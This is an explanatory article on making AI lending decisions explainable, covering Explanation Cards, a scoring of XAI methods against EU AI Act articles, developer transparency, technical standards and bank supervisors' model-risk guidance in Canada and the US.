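An Explanation Card adds the information she would need to avoid this. Günther and colleagues made one for an applicant with no savings, using a simple model trained on old German credit data with amounts in Deutsche marks (DM).

| Part of the card | What this applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Decision and counterfactual | The system refused the loan because of a lack of savings; savings of 100 DM would change that |
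| Where the advice holds | Any amount above 100 DM works, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account |
| What does not matter | Housing and other possible loans |
| What could undo it | A change in other circumstances, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants |
| Similar applicants | People under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 DM get the same refusal and the same advice |

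Behind the second row is a mathematical condition. Let f(x) be the model's score for an applicant with characteristics x, where a score of at least t earns a loan (the reverse of the lender's refusal score). A counterfactual is stable if it lies inside a region, with lower limits l and upper limits u, where

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

Everyone in the region gets the loan. Günther and colleagues prove that a reader can learn nothing reliable about the model's behaviour from a counterfactual unless there is a region like this around it, or the same change works for everyone in a region around the original application. The region could be tiny, so the card also has to show its size.

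The second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP to check a prediction of heart disease. A plot of SHAP scores against age may rise even though the model would predict a lower risk if this patient were older. This can happen because changing the age also changes the scores for other factors, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot doesn't show those changes. The card adds two lines showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when only age changes, for this patient and the 50 most similar ones. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of age.

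The lender could not produce such a card for its language model with the same guarantees. Günther and colleagues worked only with data in columns, and the German card describes a decision tree, whose exact boundaries anyone with the model can look up. An application written in ordinary sentences has no such boundaries. The lender could still test whether the applicant, without the missed payments, would get the loan if they were also two years older, had moved house or earned slightly less, and report the results as tests rather than guarantees. Nobody has tried the cards on real readers, so they may be too much for an applicant to take in.

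### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could use the cards to meet Article 13, and that deployers could draw on them for explanations under Article 86. Neither article names a method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which methods suit which articles. They rated ten widely used methods that work on any type of model from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether a method's explanations include only factors that mattered and whether similar cases get similar explanations. They had ChatGPT draft the ratings from the literature, then changed every one.

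A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The properties belong to three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Within each category, the score is

Σ (weight × rating / 5) / Σ weight

and the overall score is the average of the categories that the article requires. For Article 86, SHAP has ratings of 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for using few factors. Its category scores are therefore 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60, which average 0.80. Applying the formula to the published ratings gives these results for Article 86:

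| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Few factors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A score for each factor | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short rule that is usually enough for the same output | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | A set of rules, chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
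| LIME | A simple weighted sum | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical documentation under Article 11, with 0.76. RuleSHAP came second in both cases. The rankings stayed the same when the researchers raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2.

They did not vary the ratings themselves, which are the weaker part of the calculation. SHAP's two ratings of 5 are for exact values, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful. For a long application, exact values would take too much computation, so a lender would have to use approximations. If both ratings fell to 3, SHAP's overall score would be 0.67, just behind Anchors. DiCE has a stability rating of only 1 because its search is partly random and finds different counterfactuals each time. A lender that always tests the same list of edits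 would not have this problem. If that raised the stability rating to 4, the counterfactual method would also score 0.80.

The study is therefore weak evidence that SHAP is the best choice for a refusal letter. It did not test any models, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The study is more useful for showing that the articles have different requirements. An applicant should get a short explanation of one case, while the technical documentation should describe the whole system in detail, so one method will rarely suit both.

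### What only the model's developer can supply

The lender cannot find out through testing what data its rented model was trained on. It needs the developer to describe that data for the lender's technical documentation, in at least enough detail to show whether it included old lending decisions. The lender also needs the developer's own test results, a list of known faults, advance notice of any change to the model, and a promise to keep the old version running long enough to deal with complaints. Only the developer can test the model's internals or give the lender enough access to do so.

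The Foundation Model Transparency Index indicates how much of this developers publish. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025 the companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people used the models after release and with what effects. A lender checking for inherited bias would want the information about training data, and one looking for problems in other lenders' systems would want the information about use and effects.

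Scores vary widely around the average. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A lender that expects to have to document its system therefore has good reason to compare vendors before choosing a model. It can also ask for access to unpublished information as a term of the written agreement that Article 25 of the AI Act will require, though a small lender may have little power to insist.

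### Technical standards

Under the AI Act, a developer that follows the official European standards can presume that it meets the requirements they cover. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards, and the presumption starts only when the EU's *Official Journal* lists them. In October 2026, Günther and colleagues described the standards as still in development. For now, a developer has to decide for itself what makes a system "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13, and it may be wrong.

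ISO/IEC TS 6254, which two global standards organisations published in 2025, already covers explainability. It describes methods of explaining AI systems and relates them to the aims of different groups, including developers, users and regulators, over the life of a system. A lender could use it as a checklist when choosing methods. But it is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard, and it offers guidance rather than a pass-or-fail test for explanations. Following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

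### What financial supervisors expect

Banks also answer to supervisors, who worry more about losses from a faulty model than about one applicant's letter. Their rules on "model risk" predate today's language models and fit them badly, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explained in their September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that few mentioned explainability but most implicitly required it. Supervisors expected a bank to document a model's theory and assumptions, and independent staff to judge whether these were sound. A bank can do this for a scorecard, but it has no theory to document for why a language model adds 0.45 to the refusal score when an applicant has missed payments.

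Some guidelines also set out a process for approving changes to a model, but it is unclear what counts as a change when a model updates automatically. Rules for bought models differ widely. The Emirati central bank treats a model as unfit for use if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts checks based on the best information available. Most guidelines require more checks for riskier models, and complexity raises the risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

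They propose that supervisors accept less explainability in some cases. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one. If the model fell only slightly short of the explainability standard and performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could allow it with safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the results are stable, closer human oversight, an automatic cut-off for extreme situations, and readiness to stop using the model as soon as a fault appears. For models that help set a bank's minimum capital, the supervisor could limit the types of loan they cover or how far the models can lower the requirement.

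This is a sensible trade-off for risks that fall on the bank. The lender would have to show that its language model predicts missed repayments clearly better than a scorecard, including under unusual conditions, and it could measure this. But even with a supervisor's permission, the lender would still have a duty to give applicants the actual reasons for its decisions.

Canada has moved partway toward what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend. The final version of Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. Firms had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI says in a letter about the guideline that it added some throughout a model's life cycle. Before building a model, a firm should decide how explainable it needs to be, considering the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Independent reviewers then check whether the outputs are explainable enough for that use. A firm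 may approve a model despite known weaknesses if it compensates for them or can justify using the model anyway.

The United States moved the other way in April 2026. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced new guidance that it had issued with two other federal agencies. The guidance replaced rules from 2011 and excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. The agencies also said they would not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The result is odd for the design in which a language model extracts facts and a scorecard makes the decision. The guidance covers the scorecard, which anyone can explain, if the lender built it by statistical analysis, but it does not cover the language model. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers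 must sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems.

| | Canada, Guideline E-23 | US agencies, April 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 |
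|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners |
| Generative AI | Within its broad definition of a model | Excluded | Main focus |
| Effect on firms | Regulator's expectations from May 2027 | Not enforceable | No new expectations |

The OCC's framework has sixteen parts, including testing, documentation and outside vendors, but none has explainability in its title. The OCC says that controls could be stricter for systems that might do more harm, whatever their technical sophistication. The framework covers credit decisions, so an examiner could well ask the lender for its logs and test results. But *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. State regulators,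 who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### Whether matching human explanations is enough

Lawyers disagree about how much this evidence is worth. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the US law firm Debevoise, argues that critics hold AI to a standard that people do not meet. A loan officer who refuses a mortgage cannot say exactly how much each fact mattered, or whether a gloomy view of the economy played a part. The law requires only the main reasons, which Debevoise calls "rationale explainability" and separates from "model explainability", an account of the inner workings. Debevoise concludes that explanations as good as those we expect from people are already possible for most decisions by generative AI.

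*The Explainability Illusion* (2025), published in the National Law Review by another law firm, Jones Walker, argues instead that firms produce statements such as "credit score (40%), income ratio (30%)" that satisfy the rules but reveal little about how the system decided. Managers who read these statements may believe they understand the system and fail to notice when it goes wrong. The article refers to recent enforcement actions but names none, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is. The concern is plausible, though, because nearly half of the UK financial firms surveyed in 2024 said they only partly understood the AI they used.

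Debevoise is right about what the law requires. Its example of an acceptable system is a CV-scoring tool that can report the two factors that weighed most in its decision. But Debevoise does not establish that a language model can do this reliably, which is disputed, and it says itself that a model's explanation of its own decision is almost certainly inaccurate. The main reasons therefore have to come from tests such as the lender's.

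Those tests also give models an advantage over people in the comparison, because models are easier to retest. A lender can remove the missed payments from an application and run its model again, repeatedly, but a loan officer can't forget having seen them. It is reasonable to expect more evidence about a model than about an officer, both because the model can be tested this way and because one fault in it can affect every applicant, while a biased officer sees only some of them.

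Jones Walker wants regulators to focus less on individual explanations and more on how systems are built, tested and monitored. Monitoring would catch some faults that can't be seen in any single letter, but it would leave the applicant with no stated reasons to contest, and it would not satisfy the GDPR or US credit law. Regulators can instead check whether the letters accurately explain the model's decisions. An auditor could take a sample of refusals, use the stated reasons to predict what the model would do if certain facts changed, and then run the model with those changes. If the predictions were often wrong, the lender would have to stop sending the letters, even if its documentation was in order.
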